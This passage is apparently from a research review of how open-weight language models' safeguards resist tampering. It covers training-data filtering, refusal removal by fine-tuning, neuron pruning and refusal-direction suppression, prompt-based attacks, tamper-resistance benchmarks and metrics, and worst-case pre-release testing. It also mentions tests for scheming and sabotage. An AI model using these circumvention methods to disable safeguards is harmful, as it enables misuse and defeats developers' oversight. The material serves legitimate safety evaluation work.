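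*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which a series of filters had removed text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. These models scored close to chance on tests of the missing knowledge and kept their general abilities. Even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, they scored well below models trained on unfiltered data.

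For comparison, the 100 harmless examples that undid RepNoise would total 30,000 tokens, a ten-thousandth as many, if they averaged 300 tokens each. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different models and measured different things, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Filtering also has drawbacks. Casper and colleagues note that the filters in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each document, need stricter filters.

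Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific or engineering domains. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, or niche scientific topics does not make safeguards more durable. One likely reason is that a model can pick up a tendency from very few examples and can fill a narrow gap in its knowledge from what it knows about neighbouring topics.

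### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

The clearest limit on filtering is that a model can use a fact it hasn't memorised. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper, it answered questions about biological threats well. Many models can now search the web, so they may be able to find such texts themselves.

That doesn't necessarily make a filtered model as dangerous as an unfiltered one. People who know a subject are better at searching for information about it, because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. The same may be true of language models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

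Combining filtering with Circuit Breaker helped against harmful information in the prompt, because Circuit Breaker can disrupt a harmful answer wherever the facts came from. This added protection did not survive tampering. Filtering is harder to remove than Circuit Breaker, but it offers little protection when the prompt contains the answer.

Developers could also teach a model false information about hazardous procedures, so that someone who removes its refusals gets wrong answers. Casper and colleagues describe this as a possible complement to refusal and unlearning. So far the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to differently worded questions, and changing one belief can affect related ones. A correct textbook in the prompt might defeat this safeguard as well.

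### Skills that can't be cut out cleanly

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening cyber defence. Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because much of it is ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a bug has most of the skill needed to exploit one, and no developer would remove that skill from a coding model.

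Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) asks whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. The company, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, is mainly interested in capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and thinks the early evidence from filtering justifies more work. It also says the separation might fail because a model that reasons well might work out what the filter removed, and because the line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too unclear for filtering to work.

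The first of these problems would get worse as models improve. A 6.9-billion-parameter model that scores at chance on biology questions may be unable to reason its way to the answers. *Deep Ignorance* can't show whether a much more capable model would have the same gap after the same filtering.

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran ordinary safety tests and a fine-tuning study to find out what the model could do at worst. It concluded that release was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open models. This reasoning doesn't depend on refusal or any other safeguard surviving fine-tuning, but it would not justify releasing a model much more capable than the open models already available.

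### What can still defeat both safeguards

A model with filtered training data and trained refusal has two safeguards that work in different ways. The table shows how different kinds of interference would probably affect each, given the results above.

| Interference | Refusal | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the refusal direction | Can fail | Stays missing |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless data | Can weaken | Stays missing |
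| Putting a relevant textbook in the prompt | May still work | No longer matters |
| Fine-tuning on the missing subject and on answers to harmful questions | Can fail | Partly returns |

The second row shows a real gain for safety. A business that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, but it won't teach the model about pathogens.

The combination protects less against a deliberate tamperer than two separate safeguards might suggest. One training run can attack both, as in the fourth row, so the work overlaps. Even if the tamperer had to attack them separately, removing refusal takes so little effort that nearly all of the work would be replacing the knowledge. A tamperer who suppresses refusal can avoid that work too by putting the right documents in the prompt. The remaining difficulty is finding those documents and knowing which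 to trust, which lies outside the model.

Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning can also share a weakness to tampering that involves no training. A safeguard that takes effect only during training, for example, cannot stop such tampering. In 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct (whose developers built safety into its pretraining), and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. One kind of attack combined a malicious system prompt with a prewritten start to the reply, and the other suppressed refusal in the model's activations. The attacks substantially increased harmful answers on safety benchmarks without any training.

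The result is stronger evidence about refusal than about missing knowledge. Safety benchmarks mostly measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, and a model can comply but get the facts wrong. SafeLM also tries to shape a model's tendencies through its training data, an approach for which Casper and colleagues found little evidence of durability. To find out whether a model like those in *Deep Ignorance* is still safer once its refusals are gone, researchers would have to check both whether it answers and whether its answers are correct.

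Filtering and refusal can also fail together without any tampering, because both depend on someone's decision about what counts as dangerous. If a developer uses the same list of hazardous topics to filter the pretraining data and to write the refusal examples, a topic missing from the list will get past both. Having separate groups of experts write the two lists would reduce the number of shared omissions, though Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

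## Measuring resistance to tampering with the weights

A developer who trains a model to keep refusing after tampering needs to know how much extra work the training creates for a tamperer. The attack success rate alone doesn't show this, because it depends heavily on how the testers tamper. For example, Xie and colleagues removed about 3,700 neurons from an undefended Qwen2.5-7B in three tests, choosing the neurons by a different method each time. The model gave 279, 238 and 87 harmful answers to the same 313 prompts.

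### What a sound test needs

Testers should begin by describing their threat model, meaning what they assume about the tamperer's abilities and resources. Otherwise a defence can look strong only because the simulated tamperer was weak. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested a defence called Booster against a weak and a strong version of the same fine-tuning attack. The weak version ran for at most 64 steps on data that was 98% harmless. It raised the harm score of an undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score reached only 0.07 when the researchers had first trained the model with a well-tuned version of Booster. After the strong attack, the model scored at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tried.

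Testers also need to run a new search on each defended model for the parts that refusal depends on. In the earlier toy example, a model trained with its ten strongest neurons switched off still refuses without them, so testers who removed only those ten would wrongly conclude that neuron removal doesn't work. A new search would find 14 neurons whose removal stops the model refusing.

Even a new search can select the wrong neurons and make a model look more robust than it is. In Xie and colleagues' main test, with neurons removed, the undefended Gemma-7B gave only 62 harmful answers, but it gave 211 after SN-Tune, a defence that hardly changed the results for any other model. The lower count therefore probably reflects a poor choice of neurons more than any strength in Gemma's refusal.

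Fine-tuning has many settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and a tamperer can try several combinations and keep the best result. A test with one combination can therefore underestimate what a tamperer could achieve. Hossain and colleagues tested a defence called T-Vaccine. With the settings from the original T-Vaccine paper, a defended Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 7% of the time after fine-tuning. They then ran 40 trials with different settings for each kind of fine-tuning on defended Llama 3 models, and the average harm score was at least 0.70. The models and the scoring also differed, so the settings may not explain the whole gap.

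Taking the worst of 40 results slightly overstates the harm, because the worst score is partly due to chance. Testers can correct for this by rescoring that model on prompts that weren't used to select it.

A test should measure usefulness and safety on the same altered model. When Hossain and colleagues chose the fine-tuning run that made Qwen3-8B most harmful, judging by harmfulness alone, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. Few tamperers would want a model that had lost so much accuracy, so the main results count only runs in which accuracy fell by no more than 10%.

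A model's usefulness before tampering also matters, because a defence can make the model worse for ordinary users. The published TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone tampered with it, compared with 45% for the undefended Llama model.

A model can also get a low harm score because it isn't working properly. After malicious fine-tuning, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harm score of 0.76, and the 8-billion-parameter one had 0.84. They refused about equally often (12% and 10%), but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A reader who saw only the harm scores might mistake the small model's lack of ability for resistance to tampering.

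Testers can catch this by reading some of the answers, counting refusals separately and checking that the altered model still handles ordinary text. Xie and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Removing neurons from the DSA-trained Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity on harmless text only from 5.65 to 5.68, so its refusals were not a sign of collapse. Perplexity rose from 9.63 to 11.54 in Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests some damage, although the model still answered 95% of harmless requests.

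### Twenty-one models under the same tests

TamperBench applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, most of which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, of which six use harmful data and two use only harmless text, to imitate accidental damage. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the numerical form of the prompt.

Every model became highly harmful under some kind of tampering while keeping most of its ability. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had average harm scores of 0.82 to 0.85 after malicious tampering. The most effective method was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. Its average harm score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.81 to 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful data, so a tamperer would not need jailbreak-tuning.

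Developers' safety training before release made no consistent difference to how harmful the models were after malicious tampering. The chat version of Qwen3-4B was less harmful than its base version, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.84, but the chat versions of Llama 3 were more harmful than the base versions. The eight-billion-parameter chat and base versions refused equally often, but the chat version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers when it complied, so training a model to follow instructions well can evidently help a tamperer too.

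Hossain and colleagues also trained three models with each of seven defences. Four changed the average score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 in the two chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9% without preventing the harm. CTRL's training data seems to have caused the drop in accuracy, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had much the same effect.

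In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues described a method called Triplet as a leading defence. In their revised study, what appears to be the same method scored 0.85 after malicious tampering, the same as no defence. It still helped against accidental damage, lowering the average score after fine-tuning on harmless text from 0.35 to 0.26.

One of the 21 models provides some evidence on whether spreading refusal out makes it survive fine-tuning longer. It was trained with ReFAT, which suppresses the refusal direction during training. After malicious tampering, it refused about as often as the undefended model, roughly one time in ten, even though it had received more safety training, which should have helped it. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing ReFAT's results, so this model may never have learned a second way to refuse.

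Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on harmful data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81.

TamperBench doesn't remove neurons or suppress a refusal direction, so it can't show whether a model has a single point of failure of either kind. It also leaves out models with filtered training data, which have resisted fine-tuning best in other evaluations. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning is incomplete, since people who run a model themselves can much more easily change its prompts or activations.

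### The tamper resistance integral

Most tests compare a model only before and after an attack, so they don't show how quickly its safeguards failed. One model might stay safe for 400 steps of fine-tuning and another for only 50, yet both could end up equally harmful. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore measured 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning, using four attacks.

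TamperTest measures hazardous knowledge instead of refusal. Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, so it rises as the model gets more of them wrong. Capability is average accuracy on three general tests. If S(t) and C(t) are safety and capability after t steps, the tamper resistance integral is

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

where T is the total number of steps. It is the area under the curve of safety times capability. The published scores are between 0 and 1, which corresponds to dividing the area by T.

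Suppose a tester checks a hypothetical model four times:

| Steps | Safety | Capability | Safety × capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

To estimate the area, the tester averages each pair of neighbouring products and multiplies each average by the 100 steps between them. The three results are 42, 33 and 21, which add up to 96. Dividing by 300 gives a score of 0.32.

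A second model with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.8 throughout would also score 0.32, as would a third with a safety of 0.8 and a capability of 0.4. The product therefore doesn't distinguish between three very different models. The first resists tampering for 100 steps and then fails, the second is very capable but unsafe from the start, and the third is safe but not very useful.

A tamperer can stop at whichever checkpoint is most useful, so the worst point in the run may matter more than the average. A simple alternative to averaging is to take the highest value of (1 − S) · C, which is large when a model is both unsafe and capable. For the three models, this gives 0.42, 0.48 and 0.08.

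The integral also treats any loss of capability as a failure. That is reasonable before tampering, when ordinary users need the model to work, but during a malicious attack the tamperer needs the capability. A model that became useless whenever someone fine-tuned it for harm would score badly, even though self-destructing models are designed to do this.

Dahlgren and Muhamed chose to multiply safety and capability at each step because a model could otherwise get credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. Their choice adds a covariance term, like the one in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programs that fail together:

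average of S · C = (average of S) · (average of C) + Cov(S, C)

The highest score was 0.358, for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. A Llama 3 8B model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The gap of 0.005 is too small to show that the defence helped, because halving the number of examples per training step changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. The two Llama models also started from different versions of Llama.

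Undefended models can score well because the integral counts any missing knowledge in a model's favor, whether or not a safeguard caused it. This may be one reason Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.334 and the larger Qwen3 4B only 0.284.

TAR came last. Dahlgren and Muhamed give its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144. Taken at face value, the safety figure means that TAR answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% right, so TAR seems to have often failed to give a usable answer. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem on MMLU-Pro, where the TAR model didn't choose a letter in 22% of its responses. When they used a second model to read its answers, its accuracy rose from 18% to 24%.

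### Harm as neurons disappear

For neuron removal, the natural equivalent of a fine-tuning run is a removal curve, which plots the rate of harmful answers against the share of neurons removed. Xie and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 530,000 feed-forward neurons, give a few points on two such curves.

| Neurons removed | Share of neurons | Undefended | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
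| About 3,700 | 0.7% | 89% | 3% |
| About 7,400 | 1.4% | not measured | 12% |
| About 10,200 | 1.9% | not measured | 12% |

A steep rise near the left of the curve means that refusal depends on a small group of neurons. Ying and colleagues draw the same inference from a large jump in attack success after pruning. Inferring the opposite from a flat curve is less safe. The DSA curve flattens after 7,400 removals, either because the remaining refusals don't depend on any small group or because the search has stopped finding the right neurons.

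A removal curve needs to plot usefulness as well as harm, because a model that has lost enough neurons will write only nonsense and would seem safe again if only harm were plotted. A third line, for neurons removed at random, could show how well refusal survives accidental damage.

### Measures from reliability analysis

Reliability analysis suggests three further measures. They are illustrations of what researchers could report, not established metrics.

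One is the smallest removal that defeats refusal without costing the tamperer too much ability. This is the size of the smallest cut set, with a condition attached:

N(h, c) = the fewest neurons whose removal raises the harmful-answer rate to at least h and lowers ability by no more than c

With h at 50%, N for the undefended Qwen2.5-7B is at most about 3,700, if the altered model stays within the limit on ability. The DSA version had not reached 50% after about 10,200 removals. Developers could compare models more easily by N than by the attack success rate after a fixed number of removals, because N more closely measures the work a tamperer has to do.

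Another measure is the worst result across all the types of tampering tested. The table shows Xie and colleagues' counts of harmful answers, out of 313, for two ways of choosing neurons and for direction suppression.

| Model and training | Neurons chosen by gradient | Neurons chosen by a pruning method | Direction suppressed | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, undefended | 238 | 87 | 299 | 66% | 96% |
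| Qwen2.5-7B, SafeNeuron | 184 | 49 | 295 | 56% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DSA | 9 | 4 | 289 | 32% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, undefended | 305 | 303 | 133 | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DSA | 15 | 9 | 17 | 4% | 5% |

DSA halves the average risk in Qwen2.5-7B but changes the worst-case risk very little. The worst case is direction suppression, which a tamperer would choose. In Llama-3.2-3B, DSA greatly reduces both the average and the worst-case risk.

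The average also depends on how many similar tests the researchers include. In Xie and colleagues' main neuron-removal test, the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B gave 9 harmful answers. Adding that test would lower the model's average from 32% to 25% without making the model any safer, and its worst result would stay at 92%.

Worst-case results can also help a developer choose training settings. Xie and colleagues varied how many neurons DSA switched off in Qwen2.5-7B and counted harmful answers in three neuron-removal tests. The highest count among the three tests was 168 with 1,000 neurons switched off, 14 with 3,000, 9 with 8,000, 31 with 15,000 and 25 with 20,000. They use these results to justify choosing 8,000. The comparison used the same prompts as the main test, so the count of 9 may be slightly lower than it would be on new prompts.

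The last measure is how often the same prompts fail under two types of tampering. Suppose testers remove neurons from one copy of a model and suppress a direction in another, and each copy gives harmful answers to 60 of 300 prompts. If the failures were independent, the expected number of prompts that defeat both copies would be

300 × (60/300) × (60/300) = 12

If the actual number were 40, some requests would be much less well protected than others. The developer could then check what the less protected requests have in common, such as a topic that the refusal examples barely covered.

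A tamperer can keep both copies and use whichever one answers, so a large overlap is not necessarily worse than a small one. At least one copy answers 108 prompts when the overlap is 12, but only 80 when it is 40. In Knight and Leveson's voting programs, by contrast, overlapping failures made the system fail.

Researchers need results for each prompt to calculate the overlap, and the overlap is uninformative when either failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. The DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B failed on 9 prompts in one test and 289 in another. If those failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 8.3 prompts, and the largest possible overlap is 9.

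### What a low score can rule out

A score of 0 out of 313 doesn't mean that a model never gives harmful answers. If the true rate is p and the prompts are a random sample, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to n prompts is

P(no harmful answers) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the chance that it gives none on 313 prompts is 0.99³¹³, or about 0.043, which is about one test in 23. By the usual 5% standard, a result of 0 out of 313 rules out only rates above about 0.95%. This limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of prompts, so testers would need about 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers to rule out rates above 0.1%.

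Small differences between models are also uncertain. After direction suppression, Qwen2.5-7B gave 299 harmful answers without DSA and 289 with it, a difference that chance alone could explain. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test. TamperTest uses only 100 questions from each benchmark, so a measured accuracy of 50% could be 10 points too high or too low.

These calculations also assume that a model gives the same kind of answer each time it gets the same prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that answers flipped between refusing and complying for an average of 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0, the most stable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of them.

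A tamperer can take advantage of this by repeating the prompt. If a prompt has a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one in 50 attempts.

More prompts and more attempts don't solve the problem that testers may have missed an easier method. The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is the smallest effort over all possible methods, and a test covers only some of them:

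effort really needed ≤ smallest successful effort in the tests

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. If testers defeat it with ten hours of work, the task takes at most ten hours, and someone may later find a way to do it in one. If every attack fails, the tests give no upper bound and show only that those methods didn't work with the time and resources the testers had.

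### Testing what a model can do without its safeguards

Developers deciding whether to release a model can avoid some of these problems by assuming its safeguards will fail. They remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025.

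In "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers assumed a tamperer with technical expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming the model's general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

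Testing only the released model would have been misleading. On one test of written questions about biological threats, human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the version with extra training beat the experts. On other biology tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even that version did worse than experts.

The extra training made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from problems like poor time management. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3, a closed OpenAI model, completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles.

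Overall, the altered models were less capable than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, they were slightly ahead of the best existing open models. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test also gives only a bound, but on capability instead of effort. A tamperer can get at least this much out of the model, and might get more with better data or tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple. More training on the material OpenAI filtered out might also have helped, although gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model whose developers had not cut back the biology data in the same way.

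They also warn against judging a release only by how much risk it adds beyond existing open models. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass that test while overall risk keeps rising, so developers also need an absolute limit on risk.

Thinking Machines relied mainly on comparison with existing models to assess Inkling, which it released on 15 July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company said that developers can't treat refusal as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. It trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested their abilities in hacking and in subjects related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they offered no help beyond what comparable open models already provided.

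Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities related to hacking and weapons, and Apollo Research looked for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treats vulnerable users. None found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models.

The published account of Inkling's fine-tuning study covers training the model to comply, but not the specialised training in biology and hacking that OpenAI also used in its own study. A tamperer with a large budget could do both. The account also doesn't give scores or a budget, so readers can't tell how hard the company tried.

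Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. One option it describes is to offer fine-tuning on its own servers before releasing the weights, so that it can watch how people adapt the model and withdraw access if necessary. It plans to publish the conditions under which it would stop a release, but it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.
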